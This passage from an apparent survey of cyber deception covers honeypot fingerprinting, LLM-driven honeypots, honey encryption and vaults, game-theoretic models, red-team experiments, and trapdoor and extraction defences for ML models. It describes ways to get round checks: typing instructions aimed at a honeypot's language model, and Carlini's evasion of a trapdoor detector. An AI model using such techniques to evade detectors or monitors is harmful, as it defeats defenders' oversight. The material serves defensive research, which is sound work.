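Halving a small difference between decoys and real systems roughly quadruples the number of looks an attacker needs to tell them apart. The third and fourth rows have the same distance, but the attacker needs far fewer looks in the fourth, because a trait that no real system has proves that a system is a decoy as soon as it appears. A defender should therefore worry more about such a trait on one decoy in ten than about a common trait that appears slightly too often or too rarely.

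The calculation assumes that each look brings new information. Timing a server's replies 265 times counts as many looks because the delay varies from one reply to the next, but rereading an unchanging file adds nothing to the first look.

### Voting on the answer

An attacker may want to learn the true answer to a question, not just whether a system is lying. Suppose that a system gives the true answer 30% of the time and otherwise gives one of ten false answers, each 7% of the time. An attacker who asks once gets a false answer 70% of the time, but one who asks 64 times, the number Russinovich allows his attackers, can expect the true answer about 19 times and each false one four or five times. Some false answer appears at least as often as the true one in fewer than 1% of such sets of 64, so the attacker can take the most common answer.

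The result changes if one false answer appears 50% of the time, the true one 30%, and various others the remaining 20%. After 64 questions, that false answer is the most common about 96% of the time, and further questions make the attacker surer of it. This fails against an attacker who knows that the system favours one false answer, because they can discard the most common answer and take the second most common, which is usually true.

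A decoy that an attacker can query repeatedly should always give the same false answer wherever a real system would always give the same true one. Where real systems vary, as with reply times, the decoy should vary in the same way. Separate decoys should differ from one another as much as real systems do, so that recognising one does not help an attacker recognise the rest. Bowen and colleagues required the same of decoy documents.

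### Recognising honeypots

Many honeypots share details that give them away, because their operators install the same few free programs and keep the default settings. Changing the settings does not remove some of these details, because they come from how the software implements protocols, the rules computers use to communicate. The published standard for a protocol leaves some points open, so two programs can both follow it and still respond differently to an unusual message. Honeypot developers usually build on general-purpose software libraries, which were not designed to behave exactly like the servers that honeypots imitate.

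In *Bitter Harvest*, Vetterl and Clayton (2018) tested low- and medium-interaction honeypots that imitate SSH and Telnet, which let people control a computer remotely, and HTTP, which delivers web pages. In the laboratory, they sent honeypots and real servers millions of variations on the messages that open a connection. They found thousands of differences in the replies, and no honeypot matched a real server on every message. The popular honeypot Cowrie came close on Telnet, where its replies had an average similarity of 0.94 to a standard server's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A high average gives little protection, though, because an attacker can choose the message on which the honeypot and server differ most.

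Vetterl and Clayton then scanned 78% of the addresses in IPv4, the internet's older numbering system. They found 7,605 honeypots, of which 2,779 imitated SSH, 1,166 Telnet and 3,660 HTTP. One message was enough to classify a server with an equal error rate of 1.83%, meaning that when the test is set so that its two error rates match, it misclassifies 1.83% of real servers and 1.83% of honeypots.

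A test with that error rate is still useful to attackers. If one server in 1,000 is a honeypot, only about 5% of the servers it flags are honeypots. Alarms that unreliable would be useless to a defender, but an attacker who skips every flagged server avoids about 98% of the honeypots and gives up less than 2% of the real targets.

*Bitter Harvest* (2018), a post announcing the results on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, noted that the test requires no login attempt, so an operator can hardly tell from the logs that someone has recognised the honeypot. Many operators did not fix even published weaknesses. Of the 758 scanned machines that ran Kippo, Cowrie's predecessor, 72% still had a flaw that revealed them as honeypots and had been published 44 months earlier.

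Thousands of differences remained, so correcting them one at a time would not have helped much. Vetterl and Clayton instead modified the real SSH server program to handle the connection and pass the attacker's commands to Cowrie behind it. The attacker then gets genuine replies at the protocol level and has to look for differences elsewhere.

Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, review later scans that also searched for default settings and other known signs. Morishita and colleagues used only 20 signatures to find more than 19,000 honeypots, and Srinivasa and colleagues found more than 21,000. The scans looked for different programs and signs, so these totals do not show that honeypots have become easier to recognise. The totals also omit any honeypots disguised well enough to escape the scans.

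Timing can also reveal a honeypot. Delays on the simulated network links of Honeyd, Provos's program from 2002, could differ from real ones by a factor of ten, which an attacker can notice almost at once. To detect smaller differences, the attacker must average many replies because network delays ordinarily vary. Researchers have trained classifiers to do this, and others have combined timing with signs from the protocols and the system's contents. Several weak signals together can identify a honeypot in fewer observations than any one alone, unless they all result from the same fault.

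Shallow behaviour gives a honeypot away when an intruder tries to use it. In early 2018 Cowrie imitated only 34 commands, some of them only partly. A honeypot may also falsely report that it has done something. By 2004, spammers had a tool that asked a suspected honeypot to relay a connection to a machine they controlled, then checked whether the connection had arrived. This is hard to fix because a honeypot that really relayed traffic could help the spammers. The Honeynet Project faced the same conflict when it limited what intruders could send out.

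### Honeypots driven by language models

A language model can respond to commands that have no scripted response. In the usual design, the honeypot sends the model each command and the session history, and the model writes what a real computer would display. The model can also invent files, user accounts and error messages that fit the supposed owner, so two installations need not look alike.

Bridges and colleagues collect results that show a moderate improvement from using language models. In a three-week trial on the internet, attackers other than simple scanners entered an average of 2.96 commands per session with Cowrie and 5.83 with the best language model. In another trial, 18 people compared a model-driven honeypot with a static version of the same system, and nearly 80% found the model-driven one more realistic. But longer sessions do not prove that the attackers believed what they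 saw, because most attackers on the open internet are scripts, which may stop when a command fails and continue when it appears to work.

Five computer science students rated more than 1,400 of GPT-3.5's replies to commands and judged only 52% of them convincing. If each reply had an independent 52% chance of passing, only about 4% of intruders who entered five commands would find all five replies convincing. The students' commands included long and compound ones that the model handled badly, so an intruder who typed simpler commands would notice fewer faults. Current models are also much better than GPT-3.5, so the content of their replies should be more convincing.

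Even when a language model writes more convincing replies, other signs can still reveal a honeypot. The model runs behind ordinary network software, so it cannot change how the machine handles connections. It can describe a successful download, but no data moves and no program runs, and an intruder who controls the other end of the connection can see this. Programs that redraw the screen continuously are also hard to imitate by generating one reply at a time.

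Using a language model to answer commands gives intruders more ways to detect a honeypot. A model may take seconds to answer a command that a computer completes at once, and in tests of a system called OHRA, some replies were suspiciously slow and others suspiciously fast. Because a model's output is partly random, it may list different files when an intruder repeats a command, or leave out a file that the intruder has just created. An intruder can also type instructions meant for a language model, which a real command line would reject as errors. Long inputs and rapid requests can overload the model or increase the defender's bill.

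Developers have responded by using the model less. They use an ordinary program to answer simple commands, store replies so that the same command gets the same answer, and keep a separate record of what has changed on the simulated machine. Cheswick kept a similar record when he answered Berferd by hand.

In *Chameleon*, Swami, Singh and colleagues (2026) combine stored replies with a language model small enough to run locally, and report an average delay of 4.5 milliseconds. This seems very fast for a model writing a complete reply on an ordinary processor. Chameleon also adjusts how long it holds an attacker's connection open based on how dangerous the attack appears. In a simulated benchmark, this way of choosing delays did no better than the standard method it modified.

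Bridges and colleagues conclude that honeypots run by language models are not worth the cost against simple scripts and are poorly suited to skilled human attackers, who can find the remaining faults. They recommend designing these honeypots for attacking AI agents, although a language model can also learn to look for a honeypot's faults.

### Honey encryption

A honeypot has to remain convincing when attackers examine it repeatedly over a network. Honey encryption, which makes wrong passwords decrypt to plausible messages, has to fool an attacker who has a copy of the encrypted data and unlimited time to guess. Under ordinary encryption, wrong guesses are obvious. If the secret is a 16-digit card number stored as text, a wrong password has less than a one in 2⁷⁴ chance of producing 16 digits.

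Juels and Ristenpart rely on a distribution-transforming encoder, which converts messages into numbers called seeds. Common messages get more seeds than rare ones. Suppose a firm encrypts one-word instructions to its broker, and only four messages are possible.

| Message | Share of real messages | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1/2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Buy | 1/4 | 4, 5 |
| Sell | 1/8 | 6 |
| Close | 1/8 | 7 |

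To encrypt "buy", the system picks one of its two seeds at random, say 5. It then hashes the password with a fresh random value to get a number from 0 to 7, say 6. It adds the two numbers, wrapping around to 0 after 7, and stores the result, 3, with the random value. (Juels and Ristenpart combine the numbers with a different operation, to the same effect.) The right password hashes to 6 again, and subtracting 6 from 3, with the same wrapping, gives seed 5, or "buy". A wrong password that hashes to 1 gives seed 2, or "hold", and one that hashes to 4 gives seed 7, or "close".

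Wrong passwords are equally likely to hash to any of the eight numbers, so they produce every seed equally often. A thief who tries a million wrong passwords will read "hold" about 500,000 times, "buy" about 250,000 times and each of the other two about 125,000 times. Anyone who knew the firm's habits could have predicted these proportions without seeing the encrypted message.

The system must choose at random among a message's seeds. If it always encoded "buy" as 4, a thief whose password guess produced seed 5 would know at once that the guess was wrong.

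The thief can still give more weight to common passwords. Juels and Ristenpart analyse this by treating each password as a ball whose weight is the chance that the user chose it. The ball falls into the bin for whichever message that password produces, and the thief's best guess is the message with the heaviest bin. They proved that

thief's success ≤ encoder's error + expected weight of the heaviest bin

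where the encoder's error is the best attacker's advantage in telling real message–seed pairs from ones the decoder generates.

With only four bins, the heaviest usually contains about half the weight, so a thief who guesses "hold" is right about half the time. Card numbers have about a billion bins, so two likely passwords will rarely fall into the same one, and the heaviest bin weighs little more than the heaviest ball. If 1% of users choose the most common password, a thief with unlimited computing power recovers the card number only about 1% of the time, no better than by trying that password.

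Some messages, such as the RSA private keys used to log in to remote servers, are much harder to encode. An RSA private key consists of two large prime numbers, and a thief can quickly test whether a number is prime. Juels and Ristenpart hide the real primes in a long list of random numbers, and the decoder returns the first two primes it finds. For a key of ordinary size, reducing the encoder's error below one in 100,000 requires a list of more than 35,000 numbers, which takes up about 4.5 megabytes.

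The guarantee also fails if the thief has outside information about the message. A thief who knows the matching public key can check each candidate private key against it. Knowing other messages encrypted under the same password also helps the thief. In the broker example, suppose a thief learns that seven earlier instructions all said "sell". Only one wrong password in eight produces "sell" for any given instruction, so out of a million wrong passwords, on average fewer than one fits all seven. *Honey Encryption Beyond Message Recovery Security* proves more generally that an attacker with unlimited computing power needs only a limited number of known messages to recover the secret. When honey encryption fails in these ways, the data is still as safe as with ordinary password-based encryption.

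### Honey vaults

A vault of user-chosen passwords is much harder to imitate than a card number, because the encoder has to reproduce both how common each password is and how a person reuses and alters passwords. Randomly generated passwords are easy to imitate, so research has concentrated on user-chosen ones.

NoCrack, the 2015 design by Chatterjee and colleagues that replaced Kamouflage's stored decoys, had a flaw in its encoder. Its model could build "password" as a single word or from "pass" and "word", but the encoder always used the same route, so a thief could discard any seed that used the other one. A fix published in 2019 made the encoder choose among the routes at random, in proportion to their probabilities.

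Golla, Beuscher and Dürmuth (2016), in *On the Security of Cracking-Resistant Password Vaults*, proposed adjusting the generator to each user's vault to make the decoys resemble it more closely. But the adjustments revealed something about the real passwords, as Kamouflage's decoys had. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Incrementally Updateable Honey Password Vaults*, could tell real vaults from decoys 91% to 93% of the time with the adjustments, several percentage points more often than without them.

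A thief may steal an old backup along with the current vault, since synchronisation services often keep earlier versions of a file. Earlier systems re-encrypted the entire vault whenever the user changed a password. Decrypting both versions with the right master password then produces vaults that differ only in that change, while a wrong master password produces two unrelated vaults. The thief can therefore identify the real vault without attempting a login, much as an intersection attack exposes the real password among honeywords. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by keeping the old seed and appending the seed for the new password, so that a wrong master password also produces two versions that agree.

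They also tested how well a thief with only the current copy could recognise the real vault. Against earlier designs, their attacks identified 33% to 55% of real vaults with one online guess, and told a real vault from a single decoy 85% to 94% of the time. For their own design, the figures were at most 2% and 58%, close to the ideal of 0% and 50%.

The evidence for that success was thin, because researchers had only 276 vaults for building and testing these systems. In *Practically Secure Honey Password Vaults*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) assembled 63.7 million vaults by linking leaked passwords that shared an email address. They trained a general-purpose text classifier on real vaults and decoys, and it recognised the real vault 84% of the time against the 2021 design. The 58% figure reflected the limits of the earlier attacks, just as tests of honeywords give only a lower bound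 on flatness.

The 2025 group also built a new generator from a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. The best attack on it was right 64% of the time. The group then simulated a thief trying passwords from the candidate vaults on live websites. The table shows how many of a user's accounts the thief enters on average in 1,000 login attempts.

| Protection | Golla and colleagues' design | 2021 design | 2025 design |
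|---|---|---|---|
| Honey vault alone | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Excluding sites that allow unlimited login attempts | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Adding ten fake accounts | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Both measures | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The fake accounts are real registrations that nobody uses, stored in the vault beside the user's own accounts. A login attempt on one warns the user, who in the simulation then changes every password. The results in the table apply if the thief can recognise half of the genuine accounts, for instance because their websites do not send login alerts, and tries those first.

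Websites that allow unlimited login attempts let a thief test as many candidate vaults as they like. The group therefore recommends giving these sites random passwords and storing them outside the honey encryption. A thief who steals the vault can then read those passwords immediately, but cannot use them to identify the vault's other passwords.

A thief who ignored the vaults' contents and tried the most common master passwords first entered 0.50 accounts against the 2025 design, almost as many as a thief using the classifier. Most of the remaining risk therefore came from weak master passwords, and better decoys could reduce it very little. The oldest design with both extra measures lost fewer accounts than the newest design without them. These figures depend on simulated master passwords, because the leaked data contained none.

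The new generator is also slow. Decoding a vault with 20 human-chosen passwords takes about a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, and about 3.5 times as long on a phone. Every honey vault also inconveniences users because mistyping the master password opens a false vault without an error message. One suggested remedy is to display a picture that depends on the master password, so that users who mistype it notice an unfamiliar picture.

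The simulated thief did not know any of the user's passwords in advance. A thief who learns one from another breach can discard every candidate vault that lists a different password for that site. Cheng and colleagues suggest monitoring for breaches and promptly replacing exposed passwords, but this helps only if someone discovers the breach before the thief uses the exposed password.

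## Whether deception works on attackers who know about it

A convincing decoy is of little use if attackers can avoid it once they know it exists. Critics of deception use an objection from cryptography and call it security by obscurity, meaning protection that lasts only until somebody finds out how it works.

Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. This is because many people have to know how a cipher machine works, and an army cannot replace every machine whenever one goes missing. The key is known to few people, who can change it quickly, so the principle permits secrets that are small and easy to replace.

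Whether a decoy meets this standard depends on what its key is, whether an attacker can work it out from the design, and whether the defender can change the key.

### What plays the part of the key

In a list of 20 sweetwords (the real password and 19 honeywords), the key is the position of the real password. This key is only about 4.3 bits long, compared with 128 or more for a modern cipher. Such a short key would make a cipher useless, because an attacker could quickly try all 20 possibilities. It works here because a thief has to test each guess on the live site, where a wrong one raises the alarm. If the honeywords are generated by a perfectly flat method, knowing the design doesn't help the thief find the real password, and users can replace the key by choosing new passwords.

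In a set of decoy documents, the list of false files serves as the secret key. For honeyfiles, the server stores this list and the owners remember it. The method can be public, but an intruder may learn the list by watching which files the owner opens. The defender can change the list by replacing the decoys.

For honeypots, the key is the set of addresses they occupy. Five honeypots can be placed among 250 addresses in about 7.8 billion ways, which is comparable to a 33-bit key, but an attacker can test each address separately instead of guessing the whole arrangement. Vetterl and Clayton, who had studied the software, needed only one message per address. Anyone who studies the design can therefore recover the key, which violates Kerckhoffs's principle.

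A honeypot like that does rely on obscurity. One that runs a genuine server program relies on it much less, and perfectly flat honeywords do not rely on it. However, an attacker who knows the method may be able to change the attack instead of looking for the key, as happened with trapdoors that researchers planted in neural networks.

### When an informed attacker should act

Consider an attacker who knows about the decoys and has a chance *e* of picking the real item. Success brings a gain *V*, and setting off the alarm brings a loss *C*. The average result of an attempt is

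*eV* − (1 − *e*)*C*

so acting pays only if

*V*/*C* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The table applies this to three results for lists of 20 sweetwords.

| Chance of picking the real password | Situation | *V*/*C* must exceed | Loss that deters an attacker from a $1,000 account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Perfectly flat method | 19 | $53 |
| 0.30 | Attacker with a list of leaked passwords | 2.3 | $429 |
| 0.68 | Attacker with personal data, against the weakest method tested | 0.47 | $2,125 |

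If the honeywords are perfect, even a small expected penalty makes a login attempt not worth the risk. But an attacker who has personal data about the user can still expect to gain from an attempt unless the penalty is more than twice the value of the account.

The penalty *C* includes any harm the alarm does to the attacker, such as loss of access to the network, exposure of tools that the defender can now recognise, and the risk of arrest. A spy who has spent months getting into a network and wants to stay there has a lot to lose. The penalty is close to zero for someone who works through another person's hacked computer, lives where the police will not act, and was about to leave anyway. It is also close to zero if the defender ignores alarms, or if the attacker can examine a stolen copy in private. As *C* approaches zero, even a very small chance of success justifies an attempt, so decoys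 no longer deter the attacker.

An attacker who is not deterred can still set off the alarm. If the defender locks the account or cuts the connection in time, the decoy has worked, even though the attacker had nothing to fear from it. Without that response, the attacker tries the next item, and the decoys only delay the attack.

The penalty can also depend on what else the attacker hopes to gain. If one alarm makes a site reset every password, a thief with thousands of cracked accounts loses access to all the ones they haven't entered yet. The thief therefore has good reason to try the easiest accounts first.

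### The signalling game

The calculation above treats the attacker's chance of success as fixed, but a defender can change it by adding decoys or altering how machines look. *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security* (Carroll and Grosu, 2011) models this as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message, and the other sees the message and chooses an action. Here the defender knows which machines are honeypots and can disguise a honeypot as a real machine or a real machine as a honeypot. The attacker sees only what each machine appears to be.

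Pawlick and Zhu's *Deception by Design* (2015) analyses a simple game of this kind, in which the attacker either attacks a machine or withdraws. The payoffs below have the same structure as in their game, but the numbers are invented.

| Machine | Attacker attacks | Attacker withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Attacker +10, defender −20 | Attacker 0, defender +5 |
| Honeypot | Attacker −15, defender +5 | Attacker 0, defender 0 |

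If the defender truthfully labelled each machine as real or a honeypot, the attacker would attack only the real ones, and the defender would then do better by lying. Pawlick and Zhu prove that truthful labelling can never be part of an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. In the equilibria they describe, the defender gives all machines the same label and the attacker ignores it.

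The attacker's decision then depends only on *q*, the share of machines that are honeypots. With the payoffs in the table, attacking pays if

10(1 − *q*) > 15*q*

or if fewer than 40% of the machines are honeypots. This is the earlier threshold again, with *e* equal to 1 − *q*.

A small change in the share of honeypots can greatly affect the defender. At 39% honeypots, the attacker attacks everything and gains an average of only 0.25 per machine, but the defender loses 10.25. At 41%, the attacker withdraws, and the defender gains 2.95. Pawlick and Zhu found a similar jump between 40% and 41% in their example. A defender just below the threshold should therefore add a few honeypots, while one far below it would need many more to deter the attacker.

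This deception satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, because the attacker knows the payoffs, the share of honeypots and the defender's strategy. The only secret is which machines are honeypots. When Pawlick and Zhu let the attacker sometimes detect a false label, they found, to their surprise, that the defender could end up better off.

*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) uses the same approach to decide how many honeypots to install in networks that control physical equipment. It finds three patterns of equilibrium, depending on the share of honeypots, and calculates the share and labelling strategy that are best for the network as a whole. In its simulations, players who learn by responding to each other's past behaviour reach the equilibrium that is best for the defender, provided that the share stays close to the optimum.

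These results apply to players who know each other's payoffs and calculate correctly. In practice, a company does not know what its data is worth to a thief, and the thief can only guess how many honeypots the company has. The models are therefore more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for working out how many honeypots a particular company should buy.

### Real machines that look like traps

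Carroll and Grosu's defender can also disguise a real machine as a honeypot. Rowe, Custy and Duong (2007), in *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, had already proposed this for important computers. The defender leaves traces of well-known monitoring tools on the computer, slows its replies, and moves ordinary files elsewhere so it looks little used. An attacker who notices these signs should leave, because a honeypot would record the attack and be a poor base for attacking other computers.

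Rowe and colleagues calculated when an attacker who suspects a honeypot should give up. In their example, examining a new machine takes 1 minute, breaking into it takes 30, and a honeypot is worth a fifth as much to the attacker as an ordinary machine. If the attacker thinks there is an even chance that the current machine is a honeypot, its average value is 60% of an ordinary machine's. Starting again elsewhere takes 31 minutes, so staying is worthwhile only if the rest of the attack will take less than 60% of that, or 18.6 minutes. Signs of a honeypot therefore have to arouse suspicion within about the first 12 minutes, because after that even a suspicious attacker should finish the attack.

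Attackers who know about fake honeypots can test whether an apparent honeypot is real, for instance by checking how many attacks it lets them launch. In the same example, if one machine in ten is a fake honeypot, the test is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 26 seconds. The more fake honeypots there are, the longer a worthwhile test can take. Rowe and colleagues concluded that fake honeypots are very useful if they make up 10% of machines or less, but that attackers will find testing worthwhile at 50% or more, so widespread use would undermine the defence.

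The evidence that fake honeypots scare attackers away is weak. Researchers first tested whether people notice small signs of deception. Fourteen students and staff identified the genuine one of two technical texts 64% of the time, but did about as well as chance with lists of file directories. The researchers then put honeypots with increasingly obvious signs on the internet and recorded attacks for 46 weeks. Attacks became fewer and less varied, but there was no similar machine without the signs for comparison. Attacks may also have dropped because attackers examine a new machine most heavily in its first weeks. The researchers called the results inconclusive.

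A honeypot may still have some value after attackers recognise it. *Honeypot Deception Tactics* suggests that if the defender later replaces it with a working system, the attackers' knowledge of the honeypot could protect that system.

### The Tularosa experiment

*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes the experiment that provides the best evidence on warned attackers. More than 130 red teamers, professionals who attack networks to test their security, each spent a day attacking their own copy of a simulated company network with 50 real computers. Some copies also contained 50 decoys, which responded to scans almost exactly as real computers did but could not be broken into. The researchers told some participants with decoys and some without that there might be deception on the network, which made four groups.

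*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed 123 of the 139 participants, excluding the others mainly because of faulty data collection or a late start. The data came from recordings of keystrokes, screens and network traffic, and from the participants' own reports. One measure was the number of times participants attacked real computers through EternalBlue, a widely known Windows flaw that the researchers had left open on several machines.

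| Measure | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Average EternalBlue attacks detected on real computers | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Average successful attacks reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Participants seen copying valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Average decoys chosen as targets in the main attack tool | – | – | 1.7 | 3.4 |
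| Average minutes before the first decoy alert | – | – | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| Participants who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

Participants who faced decoys reported far fewer successful attacks, and every one of them set off a decoy alert before reporting a break-in on a real computer. Of their commands that contained a network address, 52% contained a decoy's. Half of the machines were decoys, so this is about what one would expect if the participants could not tell decoys from real machines.

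The warning did not help participants avoid the decoys. Warned participants set off their first alert sooner and aimed at twice as many decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think that many were hunting for the deception, and one participant admitted to wasting a lot of time on this. In an earlier pilot study, a more specific warning to expect decoy computers made people start more slowly, so the effect of a warning seems to depend on its wording.

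Half as many warned participants as unwarned ones tried to log in to a decoy. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as slower progress, but it may also mean that some warned participants suspected particular machines. A defender who relied on login alerts would have detected fewer of the warned attackers.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that decoys may work better when attackers know about them, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that a vague warning does no harm. Among participants who faced decoys, those who were warned and those who were not reported similar numbers of successful attacks. The difference in EternalBlue attacks was larger, but the significant result listed for it compares warned participants who faced decoys with participants who had neither decoys nor a warning. The researchers also compared the groups on many measures and reported only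 the significant results, so a few of the published differences may be due to chance.

A false warning had no statistically significant effect. Some participants blamed their failures on decoys that did not exist, and one complained that the network "was filled with deception". The researchers suspect that their simulated network was too tidy, and that the oddities of a real one would give attackers more to misinterpret. For now, the experiment offers little evidence that bluffs such as Cohen's warning port or rumours of fake honeypots work.

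Only one participant, who had received the warning, correctly identified any decoys. That participant also mistook several real machines for decoys and wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

The participants had one day, although more than half usually spend a week or longer on such a job. They risked nothing by being careless, whereas a criminal might lose access or go to prison. With more time, they might have learned to recognise decoys on which every attack failed. More elaborate decoys might have fooled them for longer.

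The warning was one vague sentence that did not name the decoy software or say which parts of the network contained decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect that such details would make decoys less effective. The experiment therefore shows that decoys can work on attackers who know that deception is possible, but it did not test attackers who had studied the software or knew which machines were decoys.

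*Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, a later dissertation, examined more than 200 gigabytes of the traffic recorded in the same experiment. It also found decoys significantly more effective when attackers knew about the deception, and it suggests that the effect lasts. Because it analyzed the same people, it cannot rule out that the result was peculiar to them.

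In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which computers returned false output to certain commands. The deception made participants less likely to complete a task that involved stealing data, and left them more confused and surprised. Nobody had warned them about it, so the experiment is evidence that deception can work, but it did not test whether a warning changes the effect. Other researchers have since tested warnings on AI agents, which may react differently from people.

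### Costs to users and defenders

Decoys that only intruders encounter do little harm to honest users. A working system that gives false information to anyone who behaves suspiciously does more, because some of those people will be innocent. In *Planning Cost-Effective Deceptive Resource Denial in Defense to Cyber-Attacks*, Rowe (2007) considers a computer that falsely reports that its network is down when a user seems to be installing malicious software.

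In his example, a successful attack costs an administrator 120 minutes of repairs, and the lie makes 90% of attackers give up, so it saves an average of 108 minutes per attacker. Half of the honest users who see the message also give up, at a cost of 5 minutes each, or 2.5 minutes on average. If *p* is the chance that the user is malicious, lying pays when

108*p* > 2.5(1 − *p*)

or when *p* is above about 2.3%. At that threshold, the system lies to about 43 honest users for every attacker.

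The 5 minutes cover only the interrupted work. Rowe warns that people dislike deception and may react strongly when they discover it. Users who know that their computer sometimes reports false faults may ignore real ones or waste the help desk's time. If each honest user who gives up lost an hour in total, the threshold would rise to about 22%. Users may also be quick to suspect deception. In Rowe's survey of twelve students and staff, the estimated chance that a report of the network being down was deceptive was 0.32.

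Fake honeypots have a similar drawback, because anyone who works on the disguised machine has to put up with its slow replies. A technician who finds traces of monitoring tools on it may also conclude that an intruder put them there.

Decoys can mislead the organization that planted them because most of its staff, like intruders, don't have the key that shows which items are false. An analyst could count false customers in a sales report, or an emergency team could spend the first hour of an attack restoring a server that nobody uses. Telling more people which items are false prevents such mistakes but gives an intruder more people to steal the key from. Even with FORGE's cryptographic codes, an intruder who steals a private key can pick out the genuine file.

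## False outputs and traps in machine learning models

A company that sells access to a machine learning model has to answer everyone who pays, usually without being able to tell attackers from other customers, and every answer reveals something about the model. If an image classifier rates a picture as 70% likely to be a cat, 20% a dog and 10% a fox, an attacker can use the picture and those numbers to train a copy of the model. The attacker can also see how close the picture is to being classified as something else. A language model's answers can likewise be used to train a copy, and its refusals show which prompts have failed. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) cites an earlier attack that copied paid image-recognition services for as little as $30.

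### Trapdoors against adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an input altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. An attacker who has the model's parameters chooses a false label, such as "speed limit" for a picture of a stop sign. The attacker then calculates which small change to each pixel makes the model more likely to output that label, applies the changes, and repeats the process until the model outputs it.

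By 2019 attackers had broken many defences that tried to remove or hide these weaknesses. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) proposed adding a "trapdoor", a weakness that is easier to find and that the defender can recognise.

To plant one, the defender chooses a pattern Δ, such as a small square of faint random noise in the corner of the picture. The defender adds it to a random selection of training images and gives them all the label that needs protection, *t*. Training then minimises

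ℓ(*y*, *F*(*x*)) + *λ* · ℓ(*t*, *F*(*x* + Δ))

where *F*(*x*) is the model's answer for image *x*, *y* is the correct label, ℓ measures the error, and *λ* sets the weight of the second term. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary images. The second teaches it to answer *t* whenever the pattern is present.

An attacker who searches for a small change that produces *t* will usually find the trapdoor, because it is the shortest route to *t*. The resulting image activates the model's internal neurons much as the pattern does. The defender therefore records the average activations for images that contain the pattern as the trapdoor's signature, and flags any input whose activations are too similar to it.

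Shan and colleagues tested trapdoors on models that recognised handwritten digits, traffic signs, everyday objects and faces. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of the adversarial inputs from each of six standard attacks. The models' accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.04 percentage points.

The detector also flagged about 5% of honest inputs, which matters more to users than the lost accuracy. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, only about 2% of the flagged inputs are attacks. A stricter setting flagged 2% of honest inputs and still caught at least 88% of the attacks, but most of its alarms would also be false.

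The attackers in these tests did not know about the trapdoors. Shan and colleagues also considered attackers who did, and found that removing the trapdoors did not help them. Planting a trapdoor changes a model so much that adversarial inputs made on the clean version fooled the protected one at most 3% of the time. Attackers who trained a copy on the protected model's answers also failed, because the copy inherited the trapdoors.

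After a conference had accepted the paper in 2020, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google who had broken many earlier defences, offered to test it. He needed two and a half hours from first looking at the code, as Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reports. Instead of removing the trapdoor, he searched for a change *δ* that fooled the model while staying away from the signature, by maximising

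error(*x* + *δ*) − *λ* · similarity(*x* + *δ*, signature)

Such detectors are often scored by their AUC, the chance that they rank a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the defence's reported AUC was at least 0.97 against earlier attacks. Carlini's formula reduced this to 0.46. He then improved the search by working on one goal at a time. He first changed the image until it fooled the model, leaving out any part of the change that would make the image easier to detect, and then used the remaining changes to evade the detector. The AUC fell to 0.02, and the detector caught none of his images even when it was set to flag 10% of honest ones.

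Shan and colleagues had already tried an attack based on the same formula, and it had failed. Carlini could not explain the difference in results. Surviving its own designers' attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence is secure, for the same reason that testing one attack on honeywords gives only a lower bound on flatness.

Carlini also did not need to know the signature. Ordinary attacks fall into the trapdoor, so he could estimate the signature by generating many ordinary adversarial inputs and averaging their activations. The better the trapdoor works, the more accurate this estimate becomes. In terms of Kerckhoffs's principle, the signature is the key, and anyone with the model can work it out. The observation budget offers no protection, because an attacker with the parameters can test any number of images in private.

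Shan and colleagues amended the defence before publication. The detector now compared only a random subset of neurons, which the defender could keep changing, and each label could have several trapdoors. On handwritten digits, comparing 5% of the neurons reduced the success rate of an attacker who knew the signature from nearly 90% to about 40%. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary, and a defence that fails this often is still weak. Carlini did not test the amended version.

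The following year, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) attacked a version of the defence whose signature left out a random sample of neurons, on a model that classified small colour photographs. The defence's authors confirmed that the attack's images escaped detection.

### Poisoning the answers a copier learns from

Model extraction means copying a model by training another on its answers. Orekondy and colleagues simulated an attacker who sends a model 50,000 images, which need not resemble the ones it was built for, and records the probabilities it returns. One target model recognised 256 kinds of object with 80.0% accuracy, and its copy reached 74.6%.

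Early defences gave away less information, for example by rounding the probabilities. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) instead distorted them to increase the copy's error, while leaving the most likely label unchanged so that the service stayed accurate. These methods all offer limited protection because an attacker can often build a good copy from the labels alone. On one set of photographs in ten classes, a copy built from labels was only 0.2 percentage points less accurate than one built from the full probabilities. The loss was larger, up to 23.4 points, for a model that distinguished 200 species of bird.

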